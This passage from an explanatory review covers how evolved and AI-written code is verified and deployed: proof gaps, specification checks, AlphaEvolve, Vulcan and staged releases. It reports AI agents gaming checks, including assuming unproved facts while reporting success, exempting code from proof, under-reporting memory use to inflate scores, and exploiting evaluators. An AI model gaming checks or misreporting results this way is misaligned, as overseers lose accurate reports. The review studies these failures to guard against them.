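The absence of protocol bugs in the three verified systems is impressive, because consensus protocols are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. None of the verified systems used several threads with shared memory, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of fault that a missing lock causes.

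Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. It also deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the program sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In Jones's terms, each proof had a rely-condition that the environment did not meet. One bug arose in code that a tool had generated from proved source. When a replica fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function called itself so many times that the server ran out of stack memory, which the proof had treated as unlimited, and crashed.

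Faults in the verification tools matter most to anyone using a prover as an evaluator. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after one message and missed a later message that the prover had crashed, so it reported the program as verified whether or not it was correct. A search that used this tool could have given the top score to any variant that crashed the prover, just as a faulty script rewarded some of GenProg's patches for crashing PHP.

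IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, although the server did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that recognises repeated requests, and the prover still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers knew about this omission and did not regard it as a bug. They said that their notion of linearizability did not include exactly-once execution and that the application could handle repeats itself. That is a reasonable division of work if whoever writes the application knows about it. But recognising repeats takes time, so an evolutionary search that rewarded speed would be likely to make the same change, and the prover would still accept the result.

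### Proofs written by AI

AI agents can now write both the code and the proofs, which makes verified software much cheaper to produce. The faults people have since found in it are in much the same places as before.

Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a file compression program. In April 2026, a blogger had another AI agent attack it with 105 million automatically generated inputs, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files and a memory fault in the software that every Lean program runs on.

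One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This guarantee is strong, but it would be a poor fitness function on its own, because a program that compresses nothing and copies its input unchanged in both directions also satisfies it and is very fast.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proofs. The prover confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check, but most of the proofs showed only that the code would not fail while running, for instance by reading past the end of an array. For some basic routines, the proofs also showed that the results were correct.

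One program implemented SSH, a protocol for secure remote login that derives its keys from several values in a fixed order. The agent had swapped two of these values. The opening exchange worked, but the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong key, so a test between them would have passed. Another routine was correct for the smallest version of an encryption method but wrong for the larger ones, and only the official test data for those versions revealed the error.

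The agents also gamed the prover. When an agent could not complete some proofs, it set the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp banned this, an agent marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof. Some code legitimately needs such exemptions, so an automatic ban was not practical and a person had to judge which were justified.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a later project that locked each specification after review so that the agents writing the code could not weaken it. Deliberate attacks still exposed six gaps in the project's own safeguards, which Philipp then closed. The project also found faults in three proof checkers and five solvers, some of which wrongly reported that solvable problems had no solution. A prover that relies on such an answer may accept a false proof.

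Lean has had a related fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function whose logical definition and compiled version gave different results. Anyone who let Lean trust compiled code could combine the two results into a contradiction and use it to prove any statement. The kernel was sound, and Lean's developers fixed the fault within days. Even a correct proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program, because, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes, a faulty compiler can turn verified source into wrong machine code. An evaluator can reduce these risks by checking proofs with several independent tools and testing the finished program.

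Better tools do not help when the specification is wrong. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their developers had promoted as formally verified. Nine were in code without proofs, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a wrong definition of multiplication. Bhargavan (2026), writing on the developers' behalf in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, stresses the need to document precisely what such proofs guarantee and says that the developers have begun to revise their documentation.

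### Who checks the specification?

A prover can check code against a specification, but it has nothing to check the specification against. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Even experts find this hard. Lahiri gives the example of a specification, written by the language model GPT-4, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires that every element of the result be in both lists and that the result have no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because it doesn't require every common element to appear.

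A computer can catch some omissions of this kind. One method takes an example with a known correct answer, such as [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and checks that the specification accepts that answer and rejects altered versions of it. The specification above also accepts [2], which reveals the omission. In the study that Lahiri describes, this method exposed five faulty or wrongly labelled specifications that human reviewers had missed. However, it needs examples that someone knows to be right, and because it works by altering outputs, it can't reveal a missing requirement about locks or memory.

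Fonseca and colleagues altered the program instead. Their tool disables random pieces of code and runs the prover to check whether the rest still meets the specification. If it does, either the disabled code was useless or the specification is incomplete. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet, although for one function it needed about 8,000 attempts on average. The same approach should work for evolved concurrent code. Before a search begins, developers could delete each lock in turn from the original program and check whether the program still meets the specification.

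People can also answer questions about examples more easily than they can read logic. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped to develop, looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs give different results and prompts the user to say which result is right. For common elements, the question might be whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no has decided that duplicates do not count, perhaps without having considered it before. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The questions can cover only differences between the candidate programs. If every candidate omits the same lock, they all give the same result, so the user gets no question about the lock.

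## How has evolved code been made fit to run in production?

Few people can write down everything they want from a piece of code, so teams that run evolved code in production have mostly given it a task small enough that a limited fitness function covers nearly everything that matters, and left the rest to ordinary software and people.

### Policy and core logic

John Regehr, a compiler researcher, proposed a way to choose such jobs in *Should Software Evolve?*, a blog post responding to a 2009 paper by GenProg's developers. At first he thought evolution was acceptable for unimportant software and unacceptable wherever safety or security was at stake. He dropped this view because parts of a car engine's software could safely evolve, while some trivial programs should not.

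Regehr's replacement rule is that evolution may write software that people can treat as a sealed box and check from outside, but it shouldn't write logic that developers must analyse, modify and maintain. The rule allows evolution to set the timing of an engine's valves or an operating system's prefetching policy, which predicts what data a program will need next and loads it early. If the prediction is wrong, the program only has to wait for the right data to load, so a bad policy, he wrote, "will hurt performance, but won't break the system". The rule excludes compiler bug fixes because each repair depends closely on the rest of the compiler's logic. Regehr promised a public apology and several beers if the maintainers of GCC or LLVM, two widely used compilers, accepted evolved patches five times.

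One of his readers pointed out that even a policy can be hard to check from outside, since a person may have to make sure that a memory policy never starves a program. Another noted that an engine runs in much the same conditions every day, so a large sample of tests predicts how it will perform. But an attacker can study a program and choose the input that breaks it.

The rule also works better for settings than for code, because a setting such as a valve timing is a number and cannot crash. Many evolved policies are programs with loops and lists, and AIChilles found load balancers and placement rules that crashed or became very slow on valid workloads. Under one of the scheduling policies that Sysman and colleagues tested, a database that normally answers in three milliseconds took four seconds to give some answers, which would make it useless to many of its users.

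In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about evolving such programs. The decision-making code is often short, and the researchers could follow the main ideas of every solution in their ten case studies. They also consider correctness easy to check, because one can see whether a load balancer has scheduled all its tasks or a router has forwarded all its packets. Such checks cover only the runs that someone observes, and the AIChilles crashes occurred on workloads that the original evaluators never ran. Cheng and colleagues mostly score candidates in simulators, which are fast and cheap, but they acknowledge that a faithful simulator of an operating system or a database is hard to build.

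### Google's scheduling rule

Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processor cores are idle. For example, if a machine has 10 free cores and 16 gigabytes of free memory, a job that needs 2 cores and all 16 gigabytes leaves the other 8 cores stranded, because no other job can run without memory. The same job would have stranded fewer cores on a machine with fewer free cores.

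AlphaEvolve produced a rule that helps Borg, Google's job scheduler, choose a machine for each job. The AlphaEvolve paper describes the rule as a function that takes the job's processor and memory needs and one machine's free processor capacity and memory, and returns a score. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. It has already excluded machines that cannot run the job, so a poor rule can waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine without room for it. A simulator evaluated candidate rules on past workloads, and the researchers then tested the chosen rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used.

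In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. They also valued the rule because engineers can read and debug its code and predict its behaviour.

This is the best evidence that evolved code can work alongside other software at scale. Over a year, the rule must have placed jobs in far more combinations than any simulator could replay. But 0.7 per cent is an average, and the announcement gives no range for different data centres or seasons. It also doesn't report whether some jobs now wait longer, or how Google introduced the rule. A rule that packs machines more tightly could slow down the jobs that share them, and nobody could detect this from the recovered capacity alone.

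Two other results from the same announcement fit Regehr's distinction. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made that step 23 per cent faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Apart from rounding, every valid division gives the same product, so a bad choice only makes the multiplication slower. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a Google AI chip. A circuit is core logic, and nobody can patch it once the chip exists. Google therefore required verification that the changed circuit still did the same job before adding it to the design of a forthcoming chip. Evolution could work on core logic here because people could state and check the requirement that the arithmetic stay the same.

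### A false gain and a narrower job

In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) first let a language model write complete cache-eviction rules. The evaluator ran each rule in a simulator on ten recorded workloads and compared it with FIFO, which evicts whatever entered the cache first. A rule could store data about each item, such as how often programs had used it, but it had to report the size of this data so that the simulator could count it against the cache's memory.

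All fifty rules that the search produced reported less memory than they used. Suppose a cache has 1,000 bytes, each item takes 90, and the rule keeps 10 bytes of notes on each. A rule that reports these notes has room for 10 items. If it reports no notes, the simulator allows it 11, and the extra item can raise its score even if its choices are no better. The rules appeared to beat FIFO by 3 to 5.1 per cent, but part of this gain came from memory they were not supposed to have. On a real server, that memory would have come from other programs. Some of the rules also contained memory faults that the tests never triggered.

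The researchers then repeated the experiment with Claude Code, a coding agent that could read the simulator's source code and run its own tests. Its ten rules were much better than the earlier ones, beating FIFO by 36.4 to 46.8 per cent, and did not exploit the memory accounting. However, the agent still made mistakes in the code around the rules. Several rules, including the best, overwrote a piece of the simulator's data that they were only allowed to read. The second-best rule could release the same memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. That fault was in the code for deleting an item on request, as opposed to evicting it to make room, and the evaluator never ran the deletion code.

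Dwivedula and colleagues concluded that the model should write only the policy. Their framework, Vulcan, offers two forms for it. In one, the evolved function receives measurements of the system and returns a number, such as how many servers to run. In the other, it scores one item at a time, and ordinary code ranks the items and acts on the result. Here is the core of a function that evolved to decide which blocks of memory, called pages, a computer should move into its fastest memory:

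score = fast · (1 + 0.55 · min(fast / slow, 2.5))

Both "fast" and "slow" are running averages of how often programs use the page, but "fast" gives more weight to the last half-second. A page in steady use, with both averages at 10, scores 15.5. A page whose use is rising, with "fast" at 10 and "slow" at 5, scores 21 and moves first.

In Vulcan, the evolved function cannot reserve memory or keep data between calls, so the framework can guarantee that it causes no memory errors or leaks and always finishes, though it may still be a poor policy. The framework stores the notes about each item, so the function no longer reports the size of those notes. Any locks also belong in the surrounding code, which people write once and can reuse. For caching, a 74-line template worked for all 32 combinations of workload and cache settings in the study.

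The restriction reduced performance modestly. For a scheduler that moves jobs between cloud regions to find cheap machines, Vulcan's savings were about 7 per cent smaller than those of an unrestricted search. Its caching rules beat all nine established alternatives in only 2 of 32 cases but ranked among the top three in 13. The memory rule above evolved on an emulator with a single test program. On real hardware, it beat a leading human-designed system by 14.2 per cent on that program and matched it on three others. None of these rules has the long record in production that Google's has.

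A function that is guaranteed to finish can still be slow. On average, the simulator took 13.4 times as long with Vulcan's caching rules as with FIFO, while a standard "least recently used" rule took about as long as FIFO. Scoring a small random sample of items instead of all of them reduced the slowdown in one case from 15 times to 5. The guarantees also cover only the function itself. A scheduling function that always gives one thread the lowest score is valid by Vulcan's standards, but that thread may never run. To prevent this, someone still has to include waiting times in the score or add a limit to the surrounding code.

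The researchers used a language model to classify 234 resource-management tasks from five years of papers at two leading systems conferences, and 229 fit one of the two forms. Decisions that depend on each other fit less well. In the cloud scheduler, one function decides whether to move a job and another then picks the region, so the first cannot base its decision on whether a good region is available.

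### Layers of automatic checks

When a job cannot be made this narrow, developers have to catch bad variants after the model has written them. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three layers of checks. The evaluator first checks the code for syntax errors and security violations without running its main logic. A variant that fails gets a huge penalty, such as minus a trillion, and is not tested further. The evaluator then runs functional tests in an isolated environment, and measures performance only for variants that pass.

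A companion page, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, recommends partial credit, so that a variant that passes four tests out of five scores 0.8, and advises users to express even hard limits as soft penalties. These graded scores help guide the search, but with the wrong weights a fast, incorrect variant can beat a correct one. Suppose the evaluator adds the test score to a speed score. A correct variant with a speed score of 1 totals 2.0, while a faster variant that fails one test totals 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3. White and colleagues avoided this by making any error outweigh every possible gain in speed, and Google Cloud suggests penalties of 10,000 or more against variants that cheat. A pass-or-fail check on the final winner would be a sensible addition, because a score that is useful during a search may be too lenient for a release.

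An AI agent can also check the code by reading it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system called Vesper, in which an agent reviews every variant that passes evaluation. The agent judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator, and the search discards any program the agent flags as an exploit. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 with the largest possible sum of radii.

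With GPT-5.2-codex writing the programs, the reviewer flagged 7.8 per cent of them, or 16.6 per cent when the writing agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none by the weaker GPT-5.1-codex-mini. These were the best valid scores from two runs of each setup:

| Model writing the programs | Database | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
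| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63599 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.63586 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.63598 | 2.61232 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the review helped the stronger model, but it did not improve the best valid score in any row. Every run had the same budget of 40 million tokens, so reviewing left fewer tokens for new programs.

The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewer. Without it, the stronger model's top results had scores above ten billion, and the researchers had to discard everything above 3 before they could find the best valid one. That cut-off is safe because the circles cannot cover more than the whole square, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Caches and schedulers rarely have such a limit, so a reviewer that reads the code could be more useful there. It would need wider instructions, because Vesper's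 reviewer looked for cheating, and a variant that drops a lock to save time may not count as cheating.

### A system that repaired itself overnight

Developers can also restrict which lines a search may change. Poudel and colleagues found that a comment marking code as closed is not enough, so the software that applies the edits has to enforce the restriction.

Haraldsson's doctoral thesis, *Genetic Improvement of Software* (2017), describes an early example. A rehabilitation centre in Reykjavik used Janus Manager, a web application with more than 25,000 lines of Python and over 40 users, for its daily work. The small development team was adding features so quickly that it kept releasing poorly tested code. From September 2016, the application searched for repairs to its own bugs every night.

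During the day, Janus Manager recorded every input that caused an unexpected error. After the last user logged off, it made small random changes to those inputs and, if a changed input caused the same error, kept it as a new test. It then evolved lists of edits, 50 at a time, until one passed both the new and the existing tests or the staff were about to arrive. It could change only functions involved in the error, and it could not change certain kinds of line in them, including function definitions and Python's "with" statements. Programmers often use "with" to hold a lock, so the search could not delete such a lock, although it might still have changed the code the lock protects.

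In the morning the developers received a report with suggested fixes and decided what to do with them. Over four months the system found fixes for 22 bugs, and the developers adopted all of them in some form. In the chapter's detailed account, they removed useless edits from four fixes and adjusted another four by hand, which leaves 14 unchanged, but the thesis's conclusion gives that number as 20.

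The new tests checked only that the error had gone. Haraldsson acknowledges that this could give developers false confidence, and two of the fixes show how much depended on the reviewers. One bug occurred when a user entered a time that included seconds. The search replaced the line that parsed hours and minutes with one that parsed hours, minutes and seconds. Alone, the new line would reject a time without seconds, and this was one of the fixes that needed an adjustment by hand. Another fix made the program use eight o'clock when it could not parse the time a user had entered. That was reasonable, because eight was already the default when no time was given, but a fix that used midnight would also have passed the new tests.

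The same search also maintained a script that predicted how long each patient's treatment would last and how it would end. Whenever a patient finished treatment, the search tried 2,000 versions of the script on the centre's records and installed the best one without review. Most predictions of treatment length were within three months of the truth. Two of the 73 installed versions were wrong by up to five months, and the next update replaced each within a week.

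This division of labour is close to Regehr's. The search could change predictions by itself, since anyone could later compare them with what happened, but a developer had to approve changes to the program's logic. Some specialists moved appointments forward when a patient's predicted risk of dropping out rose, so a bad version could still affect someone's care before the next update. Haraldsson recommends the approach only for non-critical systems whose users can wait overnight for a repair, which excludes systems such as air traffic control.

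Facebook used a similar arrangement on far larger programs. Its testing tool Sapienz looked for crashes in Android apps such as Facebook and Instagram, and a second tool, SapFix, proposed repairs. SapFix could undo the change that had introduced a crash, apply a pattern based on engineers' earlier fixes, or try small mutations of the code, so only part of its method resembled evolution. It tested its patches before sending one to an engineer. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* stresses that engineers decided whether to deploy each fix, and reports that they had put some into production.

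Marginean, Bader and colleagues (2019) observed in *SapFix* that developers may prefer to accept a proposed fix by "clone-and-own", copying it into a change of their own, rather than approve it as it stands. The developer can then alter the fix and is responsible for it afterwards. This suits evolved code well, because somebody will have to maintain it when the program around it changes.

### Releasing code in stages

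A staged release can expose problems in the real system that reviewers missed, since they can only judge the interactions they think of. A company first installs the new code on perhaps 1 per cent of its machines and compares them with the others. If errors, delays or memory use rise, it rolls back to the old version. Otherwise it extends the release to 10 per cent, then 50, then all machines.

Nobody has to list the neighbouring programs beforehand, because they are already running on those machines. If an evolved cache takes memory from a database its authors have never heard of, the database may slow down on exactly the machines with the new cache. An evaluator that runs each variant in isolation cannot detect this slowdown.

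A small first stage also limits the damage from rare faults. A routine that would fail 100 times a day across all the machines will fail about once a day on 1 per cent of them, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure on the first day. But someone has to notice that single failure among the ordinary ones. A lost update to a visitor count is harder to notice than a crash, because it leaves no record and the wrong count looks plausible.

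Small stages are much worse at revealing faults that need two copies of the new code. Zave's automatic redialling feature works until both people on a call have it, when the two copies can block each other indefinitely. If a phone company gives the feature to randomly chosen customers, the share of calls at risk is the square of the share of customers who have it:

| Customers with the feature | Calls between two such customers |
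|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% |

The first stage would look almost perfect, and most of the trouble would appear in the last two. An evolved scheduler could follow the same pattern if it works well only while most other machines use the old rule. It could also make the comparison between old and new misleading: if machines with the new scheduler turn away difficult jobs, those jobs go to the other machines, which then look slower.

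Monitoring has the same weakness as a fitness function, because people choose what to measure. The AI-written scheduler in Sysman and colleagues' study nearly stopped some threads without triggering Linux's check for stalled ones. An operator who watched only a cache's success rate would have seen good results from the rules that under-reported their memory use.

Rolling back works best when removing the new code ends the harm. A slow cache, for example, recovers once the old rule is restored. But the old version cannot restore a deleted file or correct thousands of wrong account balances, and if a patch has reopened a security hole, as some of GenProg's did in libtiff, an attacker may already have copied the data. Catching such harm in the first stage is already too late. Developers need backups, or they can run the new code in parallel with the old and record its decisions without acting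 on them. Running it in parallel protects the system but cannot show how other programs would have responded to those decisions.

Some faults appear long after the last stage of the evolved code's release, when a colleague adds a caller that relies on a lock the evolved routine no longer takes, or the company buys a new model of GPU. The evolved code has not changed, so there is no new release of it to watch. The fault may still appear during the staged release of the new caller or hardware. Rolling back that change would stop the failures, but the engineers would probably look for the cause in that change first.
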